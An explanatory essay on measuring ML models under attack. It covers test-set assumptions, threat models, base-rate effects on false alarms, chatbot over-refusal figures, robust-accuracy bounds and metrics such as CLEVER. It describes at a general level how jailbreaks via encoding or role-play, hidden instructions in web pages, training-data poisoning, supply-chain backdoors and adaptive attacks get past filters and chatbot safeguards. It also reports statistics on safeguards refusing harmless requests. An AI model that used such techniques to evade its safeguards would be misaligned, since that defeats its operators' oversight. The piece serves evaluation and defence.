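# Measuring AI performance against adversaries: what to measure in a model, and whether to measure how it was made

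## What changes when a model faces an adversary

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many models work in adversarial settings, where someone chooses inputs or tampers with data to make the model fail. Spam filters and fraud detectors have always worked in such settings. The study of these attacks and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable.

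A company that receives thousands of files a day by email and download might use a model to filter out malware, which is software written to do harm. The model examines each file and either lets it through or flags it. People who write malware want their files to get through. A chatbot that must refuse certain requests, such as help making a weapon, has similar opponents, who can phrase the same request in any number of ways. Anyone who buys, regulates or builds such a model needs to know how good it is, but the usual test relies on an assumption that an opponent can break.

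### The ordinary test

Developers build the filter from a training set, a collection of files already labelled "malicious" or "harmless". The training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree well with the labels. Good agreement on those files proves little, because a model can memorise them. So the developers hold back other labelled files, the test set, and measure the share that the finished model gets right. This share is called clean accuracy when nobody has tampered with the inputs. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the split into training and test data as the simple trick that the whole field depends on.

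Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write out the reasoning behind it. For a model f and n test examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, the empirical error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong a single answer is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is one minus the accuracy. What the developers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population of inputs. Three conditions together justify using the empirical error as an estimate of it: the test data had no part in making the model, the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Under those conditions, 99% right answers on 10,000 files put the true accuracy within about 0.2 percentage points of 99%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

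Statisticians call the condition about draws "i.i.d.", short for "independent and identically distributed". Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that machine-learning work has traditionally applied it to both training and test data: every example comes from the same source, and no example depends on another. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that the assumption is so important because correlations in the training data also hold in test data from the same source, so a model that learned them will still be right.

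Large models are hard to test reliably even when nobody is attacking. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, notes that a fresh test set from the right source gives mathematically sound estimates, but that developers who train on most of the internet can hardly guarantee that a test set is fresh. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers on possibly leaked examples can estimate its performance accurately only if a small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all the traffic. A transit company's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, since many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass. Attack traffic is unlikely to meet it, because attackers gain by sending new inputs.

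### Four outcomes instead of one score

Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake together, though their consequences are very different. Talwar opens with the example of a model that has 99% accuracy, where the evaluator still has to find out how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses. On 10,000 files, half of them malicious, a filter with that accuracy makes 100 errors, which could all be missed malware or all be blocked harmless files.

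A detector has four possible outcomes. A true positive is an attack that it flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. A false positive is a harmless input that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless input that it lets through. Two rates summarise them:

- true positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real attacks that the detector flags
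- false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of harmless inputs that it flags

Most detectors score each input and flag any that scores above a threshold the operator picks. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files, so a true positive rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of about 3.2 million files, collected over 64 weeks from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through some 70 antivirus products. It labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it on a later scan, and harmless if none did. The files from the first 52 weeks form the training set. The 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks, half of them malicious, form the test set. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset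 by Family and Type* (2026), the detection model that came with the dataset catches 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate of 1%. Over the whole test set, those rates work out roughly as follows.

| | Filter flags the file | Filter lets the file through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (303,000 files) | 286,300 true positives | 16,700 false negatives |
| Harmless (303,000 files) | 3,000 false positives | 300,000 true negatives |

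Accuracy is 96.7%. The dataset is split evenly between attacks and benign inputs, but attacks are rare in most real traffic, so a flagged input there is less likely to be an attack.

The same four outcomes apply to the chatbot, with a refusal taking the place of a flag. A refused request for help making a weapon is a true positive, and a refused question about the weapon's history is a false positive. Counting these outcomes is harder for the chatbot because someone has to judge whether each answer was harmful.

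### What an opponent does to the test

An attacker can break both halves of the i.i.d. condition. The data stop being identically distributed when attackers write files unlike those in the training set, or alter old ones until the filter passes them. Biggio and Roli describe the history of spam in these terms. Spammers began by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Each time, the new mail came from a different distribution than the earlier mail on which the filter had scored well.

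"Independent" fails for a simpler reason: an attacker who finds one file that gets through can send it again, to everyone. *A Research Agenda* (2019) addresses this case and disagrees with an earlier review by Gilmer and colleagues, which recommended reducing the error rate on natural test data or the total volume of errors. *A Research Agenda* argues that a lower error rate does not protect against attackers who choose where to start.

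The EMBER2024 model misses 5.52% of ordinary malware. An attacker who tries unrelated malicious files at random therefore needs about 18 attempts, on average, to find one that passes. If the developers cut the miss rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about 181. Once the attacker finds a file that passes, it works every time until somebody changes the filter. A lower miss rate therefore delays the attacker, which helps where each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but it doesn't limit the damage after the search has ended.

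An average can also hide the failures that attackers look for. Joyce and colleagues assembled a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that the EMBER2024 model's detection rate drops substantially on these files. Yet if the developers had mixed all 6,315 into the ordinary test set and the model had missed every one, its accuracy would have fallen only from 96.7% to 95.7%. Even the drop on the challenge set does not fully measure performance under attack, because the files evaded other products, some perhaps by luck, and nobody wrote them to evade this model. An adaptive attacker, who studies a particular defence and changes method to suit it, could well evade the model more often.

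A model that is more accurate than another on clean inputs can be less accurate under attack. Biggio and Roli illustrate this by plotting the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers as attacks grow stronger. One starts higher but falls faster, so a buyer who tested only unattacked inputs would choose the model that holds up worse. The curves are illustrative and not based on data, but ordinary testing would not reveal such a crossing if it existed.

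### The threat model

Every filter fails against an attacker with no limits, because such an attacker could rewrite the filter's code instead of crafting a file to get past it. A threat model sets limits by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the fullest public catalogue of the possibilities.

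Attackers' goals can be sorted by the kind of security an attack violates. An attacker who gets malware past a filter violates the filter's integrity. One who makes it block so many harmless files that the staff switch it off violates its availability, and one who extracts its training data or inner workings violates privacy. Chatbots and other models that generate content add a fourth category, misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has tried to prevent.

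Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the results. Biggio and Roli warn that "black-box" doesn't mean the attacker knows nothing. For example, some malware detectors run a file and monitor its behavior, while others only analyze its code. Adding code that never executes can fool only the second kind, so even a black-box attacker has to know or discover which kind is in use.

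The attacker is also limited because the altered file must still do its harm. A random change to a program usually breaks it, which rules out many of the tricks that work on photographs. Requests to a chatbot don't break this way, so an attacker can translate them into a less common language, encode them, or wrap them in a role-play without losing their meaning.

The attacker's resources matter a good deal, though neither work discusses them under a separate heading. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Real attackers often use simpler methods. The taxonomy describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had doctored, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Attackers can also compensate for limited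 skill by making many attempts. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020.

A usable threat model for the filter might read as follows. The attacker wants to get one working piece of ransomware to a member of staff. The attacker knows that the filter reads files without running them, and sees only whether each file passes. The attacker may add code or data, and may submit 1,000 files before the operator cuts off access. The same filter can score differently if any of these assumptions changes.

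### Where attacks enter

Most of the attacks so far arrive as inputs while the model is in use, and are usually called evasion. An input that gets around a chatbot's restrictions is a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues attribute one family of jailbreaks to requests that are unlike anything in the model's safety training but well within what its general training taught it to understand. Such requests break the same-source assumption. The attacker may also be someone other than the user, because instructions hidden in a web page or document can reach a chatbot that reads it for someone else.

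Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which is known as poisoning. Malware filters are vulnerable because their makers gather examples from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus products label it. An attacker can therefore plant files in a future training set without changing any labels. In experiments, researchers used this kind of poisoning on classifiers trained on an earlier EMBER dataset to plant a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the model classify any file containing it as harmless.

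The third way to attack a model is through its supply chain. Many developers start from a model that another organisation trained and add outside software libraries. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can deliver a model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived further training by the customer.

These routes differ in whether an ordinary test can catch them. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance lowers its accuracy on the test, but a backdoor affects the model only when the trigger pattern is present, so a test set without that pattern will not reveal it.

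### Robustness, its metrics and a measured value

Robustness is a property of a model, its capacity to withstand attacks. A metric is a rule for turning observations into a number that bears on that property. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change the threat model allows, and the true positive rate on a set of evasive files are both metrics. A measured value is the result of applying a metric to one model, with one set of data, on one occasion. The figure of 94.48% is a measured value of the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, on twelve weeks of files from late 2024. It is not the model's robustness, and it was not measured under attack.

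Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each step from a value to a broader claim needs its own assumptions, and that whoever makes the claim should state those assumptions and produce evidence for them. The three sampling conditions are enough for a claim about expected error on the same source. A claim about robustness also requires that the attacks in the test were at least as good as those the model will face later, and no theorem about random samples can establish that.

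NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, which covers a three-day workshop held in June 2021, records several calls to go beyond averages. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto wanted worst-case analysis, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted measures that identify the kinds of cases where a model fails with serious consequences. Sven Krasser of CrowdStrike, a security company that uses models to stop intrusions, spoke about the adversarial nature of that work and listed questions that measurement could help settle: what to do with unknown data, how consistent a model is, and how to compare one solution with another. These questions, along with error rates under realistic conditions, are all part of deciding what a model must score well on before anyone can call it good at working against opponents.

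Krasser also suggested that some measurements may extend to the modelling process, meaning the data, design choices, trials and fixes that produced the model. This casts doubt on whether scores on a finished model are ever enough for someone who does not know how its developers made it. The summary covers the suggestion in one sentence and does not include the reasoning behind it.

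## False alarms and missed attacks when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, and it depends on the traffic as well as on the detector. Half the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, and about 99% of the files its detector flags there are malware. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector with the same error rates would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the files it flags.

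### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N inputs, the detector correctly flags πtN attacks and wrongly flags (1 − π)fN harmless inputs, so

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

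A hypothetical malware filter checks one million files a day, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. It catches 99% of the malware and flags 1% of the harmless files. Each day it raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 9%. Catching the last ten malicious files as well would raise precision only to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to tπ/(1 − π), where t is the share of malware caught and π is the share of files that are malicious. Here that is about 0.1%.

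| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 990 | 91% |

The table overstates detection performance because it holds the true positive rate at 99%. That rate would fall as the operator raised the threshold to cut false alarms.

Low precision can also cause staff to miss most malicious files, even when the detection rate is high. If the filter only raises alerts and staff spend five minutes on each, reviewing a day's 10,980 alerts takes 915 hours. A team with time to review 1,000 of them, picked at random, would find about 90 of that day's 1,000 malicious files.

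Stefan Axelsson brought this arithmetic to computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

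Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that writes one million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. If a detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every break-in. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks do.

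Axelsson assumed the figure of two break-ins a day and called for measurements to replace it. A site with ten times as many could tolerate roughly ten times the false positive rate. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds evidence from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments on security staff. Axelsson also repeats the old observation that an intruder facing a burglar alarm does best to strike during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

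### Why accuracy and ROC curves look better

The filter in the example is 99% accurate. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, since it would misclassify only the 1,000 malicious files.

Accuracy can also change very little when detection gets much worse. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a survey of common research mistakes, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested a detector of malicious Android apps on two datasets. Each dataset combined the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps. When the malicious apps came from Chinese stores, the detector caught 96.4% of them, partly by learning which store an app came from. When they also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The share of malicious apps it missed more than quadrupled, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

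Researchers often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A good detector's curve runs close to the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same whether attacks make up half the traffic or a thousandth of it. This makes ROC curves useful for comparing how well detectors separate attacks from harmless inputs, but they don't show how many alarms will be real. False positive rates below 0.1%, which matter most when attacks are rare, are also hard to see because they take up a thousandth of the width of an ordinary plot.

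A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Arp and colleagues drew this curve and the ROC curve for the same scores on an artificial dataset with 100 harmless inputs for each attack. The ROC curve looks excellent, with 99% of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. But the precision-recall curve shows that at that point there are 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks caught. The malware filter above has the same true and false positive rates, but with ten times as many harmless inputs per attack, its precision is 9%.

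Precision-recall curves also have a weakness, because they depend on the base rate in the test data. The Android detector's precision was 93% on the second dataset, which had one malicious app for every ten harmless ones. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%. If one app in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector's precision would be about 12%.

A plainer way to report a detector's performance is to give its true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate. If an operator's staff can handle 100 false alarms a day and the filter scans 999,000 harmless files a day, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.01%. The developers set the threshold so that 0.01% of harmless files score above it, and report the share of malware that does. The EMBER2024 result, 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%, has this form, but at 1% the filter would raise about 100 times as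 many false alarms as the staff could handle. A buyer would need the figure at 0.01%, which could be much lower.

Measuring a false positive rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of harmless data. A test with 10,000 harmless files would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few for choosing a threshold. The 303,000 harmless files in the EMBER2024 test set would produce about 30, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by a third. Arp and colleagues add that developers should choose the threshold using data kept separate from the test set, and that the same threshold may give a different false positive rate in use because real traffic is so varied.

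### False refusals by chatbots

A chatbot produces a false positive when the model or a separate safeguard blocks a harmless request. Researchers call this over-refusal. Published rates range from almost zero to well over half, largely because developers and researchers test different kinds of harmless requests.

The lowest rates come from ordinary traffic. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbots, screens conversations with classifiers, separate models that detect attempts to get help with weapons and similar dangers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and its successor refused 0.05% of them over a month of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor, says the first version's refusal rate and the computing it required had made it less practical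 to deploy. Per million harmless requests, that is 500 false refusals instead of 3,800. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the new classifiers caught them all, there would still be 50 false refusals for each attack caught.

Part of the improvement comes from screening in two stages. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate check, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't harm the user. In the malware example, the first stage would pass on 10,980 files, of which 9% are malicious instead of 0.1%. A second check with the same error rates would flag 980 malicious files and 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both may well flag the same harmless files.

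Harmless requests that sound dangerous produce far more refusals than ordinary harmless requests. *PGuard* (2026) compares guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on two collections of such requests, XSTest and OR-Bench. The guard models wrongly blocked about 6% to 22% of them on average. On real harmless text queries, the paper's own models blocked about 4% to 5%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found that a range of defences caused more over-refusal on XSTest than on a set of more ordinary prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), chatbots with a single safeguard failed to answer between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts. The unprotected model already refused 8%. The 39% came from adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse. With the same instruction, the model refused 86% of 400 OR-Bench prompts.

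Figures for a single product can differ just as widely. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that under 5% of sessions triggered the model's safeguards, a figure that includes any real attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the same model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that safeguards handed about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model, and Vals AI, another firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 0.34% of sensitive but harmless requests in the consumer app. Anthropic measured that rate without the classifiers that run in the finished product, so it covers only the model's own refusals.

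### What each error costs

Whether a false positive rate is too high depends on what the errors cost. Write C_M for the cost of a miss and C_F for the cost of a false alarm. If a file has probability p of being malicious, letting it through costs pC_M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $10. The filter should then flag any file with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. At 9% precision, the filter's errors cost about $200,000 a day, half from misses and half from false alarms, compared with $10 million a day without a filter. But if each false alarm cost $1,000, perhaps because a blocked file held up a sale, the total would be $10.09 million a day, and the company would save money by switching the filter off.

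Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach in cybersecurity, where the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. That makes a false alarm less harmful, which by the formula justifies flagging more requests.

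Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The claim about robustness matters as much as the drop in blocks, because a higher threshold would also have reduced blocks.

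### When the attacker changes the base rate

The probability p in the cost rule itself depends on the base rate. A detector can learn how many times more common a file's features are among malware than among harmless files, a number called the likelihood ratio. The cost rule says to flag a file when this ratio is above

((1 − π) / π) × (C_F / C_M)

With the first set of costs, the cut-off is about 0.01 when one file in ten is malicious, about 1 when one in 1,000 is, and about 10 when one in 10,000 is. A cut-off fixed in advance is therefore right for only one base rate, and attackers can change the base rate at any time.

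Attackers can change the filter's precision by flooding it with malware. If they send an extra 100,000 varied malicious files in a day, and the filter still misses 1% of malicious files, 1,010 get through instead of 10. Precision rises from 9% to 91%, so an operator who watched only precision would think the filter had improved. Attackers can also flood the filter with harmless files that look malicious. An extra 20,000 of these, all flagged, would cut precision to about 3%. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers raising false positives to make staff start ignoring the alerts or to disrupt the operation altogether.

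Adjusting the threshold to recent traffic gives attackers another way to evade detection. They can hold back attacks until the base rate seems to be one in 10,000 and the operator raises the likelihood-ratio threshold from 1 to 10. They can then send files with ratios between 1 and 10, which the old threshold would have caught.

The average cost per file is π(1 − t)C_M + (1 − π)fC_F. An operator can keep it the same at any base rate by choosing the threshold at which (1 − t)C_M equals fC_F. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, however, that threshold could miss 0.05% of malware and flag half of all harmless files. The threshold also doesn't protect against new kinds of attack that the filter misses more often.

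## Worst-case performance and how it is estimated

The error rates above come from attacks already collected, but an attacker who targets a particular model can keep altering an input until the model gets it wrong. Against such an attacker, the relevant measure is robust accuracy, the model's accuracy under every change the threat model allows. Evaluators can rarely measure it directly because there are far too many allowed changes to try.

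### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

For an input x, let S(x) be the set of versions that the attacker may turn it into, including x itself. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the robust accuracy of a model f is

RA(f) = (1/n) Σ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ in S(xᵢ) }

where 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a single wrong answer anywhere in S(xᵢ) makes the whole input count as wrong. If S(x) contains only x, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and adding more versions can only lower it.

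Most work on robust accuracy uses images, where S(x) is easy to write down. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the usual rule lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8. Even if the attacker can only use whole numbers, one photograph has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

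An attack program searches this set for a version that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so the share of inputs for which the attack finds no error is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A lower bound comes from certificates, which are mathematical proofs that the model's answer is correct for every input in S(x). One common method calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output the model could give on S(x). The range is often wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify some safe inputs.

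Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 inputs right when nobody attacks it. An attack breaks 400 of these, and a certificate covers 310.

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 80 |
| Broken by the attack | 400 |
| Neither broken nor certified | 210 |
| Certified | 310 |

Robust accuracy on these inputs is between 31% and 52%. A stronger attack may break some of the 210 unsettled inputs, and a better proof method may certify others, but the results for the remaining 790 will not change. A developer who runs only the attack and reports 52% gives the most favourable figure consistent with the evidence. Both bounds describe only the 1,000 tested inputs, so estimates for future inputs also carry sampling error.

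Even a modest improvement in the attack can lower the upper bound. In a demonstration in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a model trained to resist attacks got 46 of 50 photographs right before any attack, 29 after a simple attack, and 26 after a stronger pair of attacks.

The two bounds can also nearly meet. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, includes a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. That leaves the model's robustness unsettled on only 40 of the 10,000 test photographs. But the model classified just 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, so it would be of little use.

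Certificates take a lot of computing. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that exact verification of a single input could take a few hours, even for a network with only a few hundred neurons. Developers of verification tools now compare them at a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared tools by scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Faster tools can raise the lower bound, but a certificate still covers only the changes in S(x), which leaves out attack types that nobody foresaw.

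### Why tests need attackers who adapt

An attack that exists before the defence is much easier to stop than one designed afterwards. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any fixed attack procedure produces inputs from one distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Real attackers can usually wait until the defence is in place and then design an attack that gets around it.

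Researchers defending image classifiers repeatedly ran into this problem. Many attack programs follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding the input, without reducing the model's errors. The attack then fails and the model looks robust. This is called gradient masking, and an attacker who knows about it can often work around it.

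To deal with the problem, RobustBench generally excludes defences that tend to mask gradients, such as those that add randomness, unless they come with provable guarantees. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks as well as from its standard package of four attacks. Its leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026.

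| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under standard attack | Accuracy under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leading model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Fourth-ranked model | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| Fourth-ranked model with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

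MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a finished model's internal signals. Under the standard attack, it seems to raise the leading model's score by 1.6 percentage points and the fourth-ranked model's by 1.0. Adaptive attacks lower both modified models' scores below those of the originals. A better attack might lower the originals' scores too, but there is no longer evidence that the add-on helps. The choice of attack also determines which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the standard scores and named the MeanSparse version as the most robust.

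Many developers of chatbot defences went back to weaker tests, such as fixed lists of old jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences using attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of them, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero.

How well a tester can adapt also depends on access. At the 2021 NIST workshop where Krasser spoke, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research described three levels of access in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021). The developer has full knowledge of the system and can run adaptive attacks. An outside inspector knows less about the implementation and runs non-adaptive attacks, while an end user can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A buyer's own test will therefore probably give a looser upper bound than the developer's could, and the buyer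 has to find out how hard the developer tried to break the system.

### Other ways to score robustness

Robust accuracy depends on a fixed limit on the attacker's changes. A model that withstands changes of up to 8 colour steps may do much worse at 9, and the score at 8 won't show it. Several other measures don't require a single limit, but each leaves out something else.

For each input, a tester can look for the smallest change that makes the model fail. Robust accuracy at a given limit on the size of the change is the share of inputs for which this smallest change is above the limit. Researchers often report only the average size, which can be misleading. Suppose one model fails on every input at a change of size 9, and another fails at size 2 on half its inputs and at size 20 on the rest. The second model has the higher average, 11 against 9, but at a limit of 8 its robust accuracy is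 50%, compared with 100% for the first. An attack may miss the smallest change, so the measured sizes tend to be too large.

**CLEVER.** The CLEVER score, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes, estimates a lower bound on the smallest successful change without running an attack. A classifier gives each class a number and picks the class with the highest. Let g be the lead of the chosen class over a rival. If this lead never shrinks by more than L per unit of change within a distance R of the input, no change smaller than g/L can close it. The guaranteed distance is

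min(g/L, R)

Nobody knows L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. The program picks batches of random points near the input, measures the slope at each point, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to estimate L, the steepest slope anywhere nearby. With a lead of 3 and an estimated slope of 6, the score is 0.5. If the samples missed a spot where the slope is 12, the true guarantee is only 0.25.

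Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate can be too high. The counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, easily fooled network. The rounded function is flat almost everywhere, like a staircase, so the slope at randomly sampled points is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Rounding errors inside a computer can have the same effect by accident, and the user gets no warning.

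Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for designers, who know what their network does to its inputs and can calculate slopes as if the rounding step were absent. They tested this on 100 images and a 121-layer network, using the class the network ranked second as the rival. The average score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither form of rounding inflated the score, and all three averages were below 0.206, the average size of the change an attack needed.

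This reply works only for a designer who knows about the masking, a case that Goodfellow had already allowed for. The comparison with the attack is also weak evidence, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change, and a score below that bound could still be above the true value.

**Expected viable performance.** McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, add up accuracy over a range of attack strengths, but only while the model remains good enough to use. If a(δ) is the accuracy under changes of size δ, and D is the size at which accuracy first falls below a chosen threshold τ, then

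EVP = ∫₀ᴰ a(δ) dδ

This score is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, up to D. The threshold should come from the application. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a machine that reads handwriting to sort post, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the machine saves. Their experiments show how much the threshold can matter. With the threshold τ at 70%, a model trained against small changes scored higher than models trained against larger ones. Training against larger changes had reduced accuracy on small ones, and the gains came where accuracy was already below the threshold and so didn't count.

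The measure can give the same score to models that fail in different ways. With τ at 70%, a model that stays at 90% accuracy for changes up to size 2 and then collapses scores 1.8, as does one that stays at 72% up to size 2.5. An attacker who can make changes of size 2.2 defeats the first model almost every time and the second only 28% of the time. The formula effectively treats all attack strengths as equally likely, but attackers choose a strength that works. The measure also takes more computing, since the tester has to run the attack at many strengths.

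The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as a model's usefulness under attack divided by its usefulness without one. If usefulness means accuracy, the leading CIFAR-10 model scores 0.79 and the certified model 0.73. These scores are close even though the leading model gets more than twice as many photographs right than the certified model, both with and without an attack. A program that gave every photograph the same label would score a perfect 1, because an attack could not change its answers.

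A tester can also count the queries, hours or dollars that an attack takes. If a filter's operator cuts off access after 1,000 submissions, for example, an attack that needs 50,000 isn't a practical threat. An average can again hide easy cases, such as a tenth of inputs that fail within 100 queries. Measuring the effort of a single attack also ignores reuse. An attack that costs $10,000 to develop costs only $20 per victim if it works on 500 companies.

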